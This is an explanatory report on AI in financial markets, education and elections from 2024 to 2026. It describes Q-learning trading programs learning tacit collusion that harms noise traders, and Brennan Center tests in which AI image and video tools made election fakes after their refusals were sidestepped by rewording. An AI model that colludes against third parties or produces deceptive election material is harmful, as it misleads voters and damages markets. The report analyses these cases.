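Markets can also fail without a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade against people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value ("noise traders"), investors who ignore news about its value, and a market maker who sets the price. The speculators use Q-learning and see only the asset's current value and the last period's value and price.

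An informed trader does best by holding back a little, because heavy buying pushes up the price. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at 50 is worth 60. If they compete and buy a total of 100 shares, the price rises to 59 and they make 1 per share, or 100 altogether. If both hold back and buy a total of only 40, the price rises to 54 and they make 6 per share, or 240 altogether. But each would be tempted to buy more while the other held back, so economists expect restraint to break down unless something sustains it.

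In the simulations, the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating. They did this in one of two ways when there was little noise trading and the inattentive investors strongly influenced prices. The programs learned to treat a large price movement as a sign that one of them had stopped cooperating, and they responded by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. The threat of this response kept them cooperating.

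Where noise trading was heavy or prices were already efficient, that strategy could not work, and the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. Aggressive trades have more variable payoffs, so a run of bad luck is more likely to make a program abandon them. This is much like the hot stove effect, except that the excessive caution made all the programs richer at the expense of the noise traders, whereas investors in the fund game lost money by it.

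The market had less trading capacity, less informative prices and more mispricing. These problems could go unnoticed for years because no single day would look like a crisis. Regulators would also find them hard to fix, since reducing noise or making prices more efficient would tend to weaken one kind of restraint while leaving the other possible.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. He has a point about the law, because competition authorities have traditionally looked for an agreement or communication. But the prices in the simulation are less informative whatever the behaviour is called, and the lack of an agreement might make the harm more difficult to stop.

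A weaker part of the case is the assumption that every speculator uses the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps produce collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They argue that firms would avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them and everyone's profits would shrink. But firms would have to give up an immediate gain to protect future profits, and many trading firms might not.

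### Markets of language models in 2026

Some newer tests have different models trade in the same market or at real prices. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1. Eight leading AI systems each received $10,000 in each of four competitions and traded US technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones.

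This variety between models counts against the fear that AI traders will all do the same thing, but there would be less of it if most investors used only one or two models. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer whose Claude-based agent kept returning to large, safe companies until he pushed it towards riskier trades. If thousands of people left such a default unchanged, their portfolios could end up much the same.

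In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had agents trade books on behalf of its employees. After short chats, the agents correctly predicted which of two books a person would prefer 61 per cent of the time. The company then repeated the trading dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, changing the instructions raised herding from 0 to 47 per cent. Instructions probably mattered less in the book trades because haggling depends more on general skill, whereas a user can spell out a trading rule.

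Central banks have begun their own simulations. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare language models with simple rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to test how they behave under stress and whether interventions change this. As of June, BIS had released no results. The Bank of England is separately working with other countries on tests of AI agents that will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

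### From a toy market to a real one

The three main simulations are working papers with a few dozen agents at most, trading one asset or holding shares in one fund. Real investors can move their money among thousands of assets and borrow to buy more of them, and losses in one market can force them to sell in another. The simulations leave this out, which makes them too mild. But they are also too harsh in some ways, because identical agents are more likely to act together than a mixture of programs from competing firms, and a real fund has managers who can limit withdrawals and regulators who can step in. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so the numbers, such as the θ of 0.85 at which Q-learning investors stopped withdrawing their money, can't be used to predict how real funds would behave.

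The mechanisms are more likely to carry over. Any system that learns from its own results and rarely experiments can give up on a good investment after a run of losses, and any group of investors can split when the right choice depends on what the others do. The language-model results are less secure because the models are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer one might well take earlier trades into account without guidance.

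Whether AI stabilises or destabilises markets therefore depends at least partly on the kind of AI. In the same fund with the same payoffs, one kind withdrew from a sound investment and the other did not. Even the second kind was hard to predict when fundamentals were middling, which is when a fund's managers most need to know whether investors will stay.

A market with both Q-learning programs and language models might be no safer than one with only Q-learning programs. Suppose θ is 0.55 and 15 of the 30 active investors are Q-learning programs, which redeem at that level. Staying would pay 1.1 if everyone stayed, but it pays 0.98 once those 15 redeem. Language models that foresaw this should redeem as well, so good reasoning would add to the run. Anand and colleagues left mixed populations for later research. They recommend safeguards that work for any kind of AI, such as circuit breakers,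 and want regulators to collect data on which types of AI investors use and how those systems were trained. Without such data, a supervisor could not tell which simulation a real market most resembles.

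## Trials of AI in learning and tests of exams

Schools and universities build skills and certify them, and coursework used to do both at once. AI can separate the two functions. If a pupil learns a great deal from an AI tutor and then lets it polish the essay, the essay is poor proof of the skill the pupil has gained. A pupil who has AI do the homework and then fails a supervised exam hasn't learned the skill, but the failing grade is accurate.

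### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

Much of the debate about skill starts from a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The pupils practised mathematics in about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. One group had only their notes and textbook. Another also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. The pupils then sat an exam with no help of any kind.

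The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but even the hint-giving version produced no measurable gain in learning. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both groups of chatbot users were doing very well.

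Researchers compare such trials in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62 per cent of it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the Turkish exam results to −0.19 SD for the ordinary chatbot and −0.01 SD for the hint-giving one. The loss with the ordinary chatbot is real but modest, about 5 marks out of 100. The exam followed practice within the same session, so it shows that pupils failed to learn that day's material, not that they lost any lasting ability.

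### Trials that found gains

Most later trials have been more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers helped instructors design their own tools, such as tutors that answer with questions, exam practice and simulated clients for students to interview. A random draw decided which classes started at once and which waited a term. The researchers then compared how much each group's exam results had changed from earlier years, mostly using supervised exams on paper.

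Scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect for individuals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The classes were mainly in applied science, technology and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. The instructors using AI had also rethought their courses with technical help, which may explain some of the gain.

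Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI for this, but all the students then took a test without it. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

The table lists these results alongside two school trials from Contractor and Reyes's review. In Nigeria, teachers guided pupils through after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes used a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

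| Setting | Kind of AI | Effect on tests without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, school mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| Turkey, school mathematics | Chatbot that gives hints | −0.01 |
| Nigeria, school English | Chatbot with a teacher's guidance | +0.24 |
| Sierra Leone, school mathematics | Guided-learning chatbot in lessons | +0.26 |
| Middlebury, unfamiliar subjects | Ordinary chatbot | +0.28 at once, +0.21 a week later |
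| 19 universities, mostly applied science | Tools designed by instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The evidence for a gain in the Middlebury trial is weaker than it first appears. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted breaking them reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but the gain on that test falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

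Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics teaching that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives a higher average of 0.52 SD from 37 studies. The lower figure is probably the safer guide to lasting skill, because Contractor and Reyes accepted only studies that tested students without AI, had a comparison group that did not use it, and included at least 50 people.

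### Who does the work

The trials differ in country, age and subject, but whether the student or the AI did the thinking best explains their results. In a simple model by Contractor and Reyes, a student divides effort between research and writing, both of which produce knowledge. An AI tutor makes each minute of research more productive, but an AI that writes the essay removes one of the main reasons to make an effort, since the student's own work no longer improves the essay. The net effect on learning is the gain from tutoring minus the loss from delegation.

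The Middlebury chat logs fit this account. Among students who used AI, about 61 per cent asked only for explanations and similar help, 9 per cent only had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did both. Graders rated the essays from the 9 per cent 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, but the essays these students wrote unaided a week later were slightly worse than that group's. They were only about six students, however, and they chose to delegate rather than being assigned to.

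Experiments that randomly steer students towards one use of AI or another are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, the students who had to do more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher afterwards. In the other two, one with a specially built programming tutor and one with written advice on how to use ChatGPT, the steering made no clear difference. Advice alone may be too weak, since students can ignore it when a deadline is close.

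How the practice is organised also matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which the most promising results on a delayed test came from building AI into a system that made pupils master each type of problem, although even those gains were marginal. In another trial, every pupil had the same AI tutor, but some also received problems in an order chosen to suit them. The researchers told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that those pupils scored about 0.15 SD higher in the final exam.

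Teachers and tutors can supply some of the structure. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. In the trial, 17 human tutors checked every message from Google's LearnLM before a pupil saw it, and the pupils did at least as well as those whom human tutors helped directly. This shows that the combination works, but a school that used the AI without tutors could not count on the same result. Greg Kestin, who built an AI tutor for physics students at Harvard, told the education reporter Jill Barshay that AI is good at introducing new material but poor at anything that requires knowing the student well.

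### Thirty months of homework in a Chinese county

In nearly all the trials, researchers or teachers decided when students worked and for how long. At Middlebury, students had nothing else to do with any time they saved, whereas a teenager at home can use AI to finish early and do something more enjoyable.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses records for 26,811 secondary pupils in a county in central China. By June 2025 about 80 per cent of the pupils said they used AI, and they had started at different times. The researchers compared these pupils' results before and after they started using AI, with pupils who never started as a comparison group.

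Within about six months, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests that they were having the AI do it. AI users who still spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

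The effect on entrance exams, which cover several years of work, took longer to appear, so trials lasting a few weeks could not have found it. Scores fell by about 7 per cent on average, but pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18 per cent lower in the college entrance exam and 24 per cent lower in the senior high school entrance exam.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A 20 per cent fall in monthly scores equals 1.4 SD, which is a very large effect in education research. It is this large partly because averaging a pupil's marks across subjects narrows the spread of scores. In a single subject the effect would be about half as large, which is still more than three times the loss in the Turkish trial. Pupils also chose whether to use AI and reported from memory when they had started. Some might have started because they were already losing interest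 in school.

Strömberg and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this last objection. Before the users started using AI, their scores had followed almost the same path as other pupils' scores, and only five pupils without AI had a comparable fall. The two-year figures deserve more caution because they are based on pupils who started by mid-2023, when few others in the county used AI and mainland China had banned ChatGPT.

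### International test scores

National data can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed. In September 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published results from PISA 2025, its test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. The OECD (2026) reports that 46 per cent of students in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and that reading scores have fallen steeply since 2022. Higher-performing students tend not to use AI, according to an OECD summary.

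This correlation could arise because AI weakens learning or because pupils who are already struggling turn to it for help. The timing does not settle which, because the fall recorded in 2022, which the OECD calls "unprecedented", came before chatbots were in common use. Education International, a federation of teaching unions, blames shorter attention spans and a lack of teachers as well as excessive use of AI (*New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage*, 2026). Pupils may also be making less effort in the test itself. Schleicher (2026) explains in *Insights and Interpretations* that they do not revise for PISA and that it does not affect their grades. The share who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 per cent.

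AI also reached most of these countries at about the same time, so there is no good control group. The OECD plans to publish a fuller analysis of digital learning in May 2027. It may show more about how pupils use such tools, but it will also lack a good control group.

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* reports that students who had used AI did up to 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. This figure matches the Turkish trial's and very probably comes from it, so it should not count as a second result.

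### Grades that no longer track learning

Grades are useful as certificates if people who know more tend to get higher grades. In the Chinese county, AI raised homework scores while exam scores fell, so a school that graded on homework would have rewarded the pupils who were learning least. Grades on the Middlebury essays had the same defect, although the markers held master's degrees or doctorates.

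AI could do much school and university work several years ago. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which two Chinese models answered about 90 per cent of ordinary school questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 72 per cent of questions from the harder college entrance exam. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 test of AI on university course assessments, found that the models did well at recalling facts, and warned that courses which assess students at home were vulnerable to AI use. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad, and a determined student could now have AI do all but a few written assignments at school or first-degree level.

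Most students could easily use AI to cheat. Strömberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 84 per cent of upper-secondary students in the United States said they had used AI for schoolwork in 2025, and at Middlebury the figure had passed 80 per cent by the time of the experiment. These figures include students who only asked for an explanation, so they don't measure how many cheat.

### What detection tools can prove

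Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text has improved. Contractor and Reyes used a commercial detector called Pangram 4 and cite an independent evaluation in which Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. In their own experiment, Pangram 4 flagged 86 per cent of the text from students who had delegated the whole task to AI.

The detector also flagged 6.6 per cent of the text from students who were not allowed AI. Some of these students may have broken the rules, although proctors were watching and only about 1 per cent admitted using AI. The rest of the flagged text would be false alarms. A week later, when the same group wrote with no outside resources, the detector flagged only 0.3 per cent, which suggests that the students' natural style was not the main cause.

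Even a detector with a low error rate will wrongly flag many essays if it checks enough of them. If a university receives 50,000 honest essays a year and its detector wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of them, the result is 150 false accusations. An honest student has no easy way to prove that a paragraph is their own.

Even a better detector would measure who wrote the words, not what the student knows. At Middlebury, a detector flagged 21 per cent of the text from students who had used AI mainly for explanations, and that group did better on the first test than the students without AI. A university that punished everyone with flagged text would punish some of the students who had learned most. A flag is therefore better used as a reason to talk to a student about the work than as a basis for a grade.

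### Supervised exams and open classrooms

Supervised exams protect the validity of a certificate more reliably. The engineering study recommends in-person exams for courses that mainly test recall and, where those are impossible, assignments designed on the assumption that students will use AI. Both approaches are already in use. Li and colleagues could measure learning at many universities because the courses they studied still had supervised exams, but they had to leave out classes that allowed AI in exams. Governments have moved more slowly. Hürriyet Daily News cites a 2025 study in which 10 of 23 European countries had included generative AI in their education strategies, though doing so does not by itself change how students are examined.

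A course can usually switch to supervised assessment within a year, but supervision takes staff time and limits what the course can test. Giving 300 students a 20-minute oral exam each takes 100 hours of staff time, or 200 with two examiners. A written exam needs less staff time because a few invigilators can watch a whole hall. But neither kind of exam tests whether a student can work on a problem for weeks, find sources and revise a long argument, which a dissertation was meant to certify. A short oral exam on a dissertation is a reasonable compromise, since a student who did not do the work will struggle to defend it.

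Universities have some good reasons to let students use AI freely. A ban on using it at home is almost impossible to enforce and puts students who obey at a disadvantage. Graduates will often work with AI, so employers may want to know what they can do with it. Open access can also help people learn, as it did at Middlebury. But an assessment taken with AI certifies what the student and the software can do together, and employers who need someone to spot the software's mistakes must know what the student can do alone. If universities stop certifying that, employers will have to test it themselves, and AI has also made job applications less informative.

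Schools could sensibly allow AI while students are learning and exclude it from at least some of the exams that count. This helps keep certificates reliable, but the Chinese results suggest that it does not ensure students learn. Those pupils faced a supervised college entrance exam that determines where they can study, which is about as strong an incentive to learn as a school system can offer, yet most of them still appear to have had AI do their homework. The exam was years away, while the homework was due that week. Regular supervised tests might make pupils face the consequences sooner, although the county already held exams every month. Teachers probably also need to change the homework, or move more of the practice into lessons where they can see who is doing it.

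### How long repair takes

A university that has awarded unreliable grades can mostly recover its ability to certify students' abilities. It can supervise its next exams, and anyone who needs to know what an earlier graduate can do can test that person. The examiners, questions and rooms needed for this are still available.

Lost skill is harder to restore because later lessons build on earlier ones. A pupil who has let AI do three years of algebra has to learn it while classmates move on to calculus, and the school has to find time to teach it. None of the studies followed pupils who gave up AI to see whether they caught up, so there is no good estimate of how long catching up takes. There is also no evidence that the loss is permanent, and adults do return to study.

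Schools and pupils may already be adapting. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered exam scores by around 25 per cent in early 2023 but only 16 per cent in June 2025. They call this evidence suggestive, and a 16 per cent loss would still be very large.

Recovery depends on noticing the problem, and students do not judge it reliably. At Middlebury, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores in the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0. Experience may therefore correct the error, but these students had just sat a test without AI, a check that pupils who do all their work with AI do not get.

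A loss of expertise among teachers would be the slowest to repair, because they are the people who would have to help pupils catch up. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant, which most used to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Average exam results did not change, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had already been weaker. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the trial covered 193 teachers and ran for ten weeks, and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

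This is evidence that AI can make teaching worse while teachers are using it. The trial did not test whether they became worse at preparing lessons without it, and ten weeks is probably too short for an experienced teacher to forget how. New teachers are a greater concern, because they may never learn to plan a lesson or judge an explanation if AI does both from their first day. A school system could replace its exams in a year, but training a new generation of teachers would take many years and enough experienced teachers to train them. Some economists have modelled the same process across a whole society.

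## What happened in elections from 2024 to 2026

The persuasion experiments did not settle whether AI can disrupt a real election. AI-made material has appeared in many elections since 2024, often as deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. IT-Online's *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 235 election-related incidents in 46 countries, with 52 to 74 a year from 2024 onwards. Surfshark counted only incidents that reached the news, so its totals partly depend on how much journalists cover the subject.

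### What protects each stage

An election has several stages, and AI could disturb any of them. The means of putting things right differ a great deal.

| Stage | What AI could disturb | What could detect or reverse the error |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The voter roll, through fake applications or mass challenges to genuine voters | Checks against official records; provisional ballots, which officials count once they confirm the voter is eligible |
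| Campaign | Voters' beliefs about candidates and issues | Reporters, rival campaigns and online platforms; in extreme cases, a rerun |
| Voting | Information about when, where and how to vote | Election offices and hotlines; court orders to keep polls open longer |
| Count | Software that reads ballots or adds up votes | Paper ballots, audits and recounts |
| Certification | Officials' willingness to confirm the result, through fabricated evidence of fraud | Courts, which can order officials to certify |
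| Acceptance by the losers | Belief that the result is genuine | Published audits and court rulings, if people trust them |

The count is the best-protected stage wherever voters mark paper ballots, because auditors can check a surprisingly small sample. Suppose that a machine count gives the winner a lead equal to 2 per cent of all ballots. Each misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, by taking one from one candidate and giving it to the other. If the wrong candidate won, the machine must therefore have misread at least 1 per cent of the ballots. Auditors draw n ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. If the result is wrong, the chance that they find no error is at most

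(1 − 0.01)ⁿ,

which falls below 5 per cent at about 300 ballots. The number depends on the size of the lead and hardly at all on how many people voted. A lead of 0.2 per cent would require about 3,000 ballots. If the auditors do find errors, they check more, and if necessary they count everything by hand. An attacker who used AI to find a flaw in the voting software would face the same odds, provided officials had kept the paper safe.

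Nothing comparable exists for the campaign, since the secret ballot stops officials from tracing the votes that a fake recording has changed.

### The elections of 2024

The best-known American case was a phone call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. It imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Tuquero (2024) reports in *‘Not the AI election’* that the New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Within days, federal regulators banned AI-generated voices in such calls. The political consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges.

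No larger attack of this kind followed. False claims about voting machines and postal ballots spread widely that autumn, but mostly as ordinary text or as real images edited or taken out of context. Foreign governments often preferred actors to AI. In one video that analysts traced to a Russian network, a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run crash. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

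There are two explanations for this. One is that older methods already worked well enough that AI added little. The other is that safeguards prevented misuse. Meta and OpenAI said that their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading politicians. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second is less reassuring about later elections, since companies can relax their safeguards and people can turn to other tools.

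### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026, in the congressional and state elections of 3 November. The main figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains the method. Staff looked for advertisements that carried an AI label, that news media had reported as AI-made, or that seemed to contain AI images, and they confirmed the last group themselves. AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm, estimated how much sponsors had spent on each one.

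The table gives the project's running totals. The October figures come from NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The final figures come from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) and from UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, which relays a CNBC report.

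| Count in 2026 | Advertisements found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| November | Nearly 300 | At least $187 million |

The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated political ads in the whole 2024 cycle. More than 90 per cent of the 2026 spending it tracked supported Republicans. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Salon, 2026), by the project's directors, offers only a speculative explanation, which is that Democrats are generally more inclined to regulate campaigns.

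These totals certainly undercount AI use, because an unlabelled advertisement can be impossible to identify. They are also a poor measure of deception. They cover spending on showing the advertisements, not on making them, and they include some advertisements in which AI only improved the picture. Others were obvious jokes. In one, Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. An advertisement from a group aligned with Senator Ted Cruz was much less obviously a joke. It showed El-Sayed laughing over a board game with cards that read "Death to America".

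The strategists and analysts in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* thought the ads had made little difference. Many of the candidates the ads supported lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, suggested that many of the ads were too absurd to persuade anyone. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, found none of them memorable, though he thought they had helped reinforce campaign messages.

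This is informed opinion that nobody has yet backed with a measurement. The defeats prove little, because the party of a sitting president usually does badly in midterms, and a campaign that is already behind may be more willing to risk a shocking advertisement. For example, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton won his primary after an advertisement supporting him showed his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. His side then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost the general election. Neither result is much evidence of how the advertisements affected voters. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warns in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) that a fake image can stay in people's minds even when they know it is fake.

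### Laws on AI advertising

The United States has no federal law requiring campaigns to say when they have used AI, and bills against deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates have stalled in committee. More than 30 states had some rule of their own by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common rule requires a clear label.

As of early September, 69 per cent of the advertisements that the Wesleyan project had found carried no label, and those accounted for 78 per cent of the spending. Campaigns can also obey a labelling rule without telling viewers much. According to UA.News, the label in one of Paxton's videos of Talarico appeared for three seconds. The board-game advertisement carried a label but still attributed things to El-Sayed that he never said or owned.

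Wisconsin has a law on political deepfakes, but Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* reports that it does not cover federal candidates. When Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent Derrick Van Orden a legal letter about his AI videos of her, she could accuse him only of violating the spirit of the law. He kept making AI videos, some with a cartoon duck that sounded like her.

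In a poll for Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026), 77 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said there should be rules on how campaigns use AI. A label tells viewers that an image is false, but if Ridout is right, it does not fully remove the impression the image leaves. A ban would prevent that impression but would also catch satire, and courts would have to distinguish satire from deception in the middle of a campaign.

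### What chatbots would and would not do

The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting rights, tested AI systems between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the results. Ahmed and his colleagues first put common false claims to six chatbots, in the style of people who deny election results. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes.

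Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway's video system generated a scene of ballot tampering with ordinary post in place of the ballots, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves.

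Further tests in October found that some safeguards had become stronger and others weaker. ChatGPT now drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes of fraud. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's system produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Safeguards that depend on company policy can therefore weaken within months, just before a vote.

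Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was generally about 92 to 95 per cent, but it was lower in Spanish. A Pew Research Center survey found that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one such question, roughly one in 200 adults (0.4 to 0.6 per cent) would have received a wrong answer. Few of those errors would have prevented anyone from casting a valid vote, but the number of errors will grow if more people rely on chatbots and accuracy stays the same.

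### Covert operations

Governments that want to influence a foreign election can use the same tools. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. According to Ahmed, the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them.

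Publishing the articles was a real failure of editorial checking, but the number published doesn't show how many people read them or whether they changed any votes. OpenAI could detect the operation because the operatives used its product. A group that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company, so company disclosures probably give a better picture of careless operations than of competent ones.

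Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the BBC reported that a Russian-funded network was paying Moldovans to post propaganda against the governing pro-European party and teaching them to write posts with ChatGPT. The party kept its majority, with about 50 per cent of the vote. Moldovan authorities had been expecting interference, and days before the vote the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties over illegal financing. We therefore can't tell whether the propaganda failed by itself or because officials acted. Excluding parties also harms democracy by limiting voters' choices.

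Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it at once and won with 63 per cent of the vote. A false withdrawal is easy to correct because the candidate can deny it. Her lead was also large enough to hide any votes the video lost her.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election because of what had happened online. The far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote, although most polls had put him below 10. The court ordered a recount, which did not change the result, and at first confirmed the round on 2 December.

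Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents on a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. They described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and payments to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the court annulled the entire election. The recount could not have revealed the TikTok campaign, because officials had counted the votes correctly the first time.

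The evidence that AI played a significant part is weak. The court objected to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it identified no AI-made material that had misled voters and did not estimate how many votes had changed. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broad sense, and the accounts may well have exploited it, but people ran campaigns of that kind long before chatbots existed. Surfshark lists only one deepfake incident for Romania. The evidence of undeclared promotion is stronger, although it is less clear who was behind it. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the promotion to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

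Replacing the annulled election took more than five months. Iohannis stayed on after his term had ended, then resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment. Election officials barred Georgescu from standing again. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun on 18 May with about 54 per cent. The loser, George Simion, asked the court to annul that result as well, but it refused.

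Romanian voters did eventually choose a president who took office. But people who had voted for the first-round winner could not vote for him again, and some of them will have concluded that the real interference came from the court. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Annulment could also encourage more manipulation, because if suspicious accounts are enough to cancel an election, anyone who expects to lose has a reason to create some in support of the other side.

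### Why a normal result proves little

None of these elections provides good evidence that AI changed who won, but an effect large enough to decide a close race could be too small to detect. If an advertisement persuaded one voter in 200 to switch sides, the margin would move by one percentage point. In an experiment that randomly showed the advertisement to some voters and not others, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference in a candidate's vote share.

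Researchers studying a real election also have no control group. Sponsors choose to advertise in close races, where much else is going on, so comparing districts with and without AI advertisements would mix the advertisements' effect with the effects of everything that made those districts competitive. Researchers cannot measure exposure to unlabelled videos that nobody recognised as AI-made, or to private conversations with chatbots.

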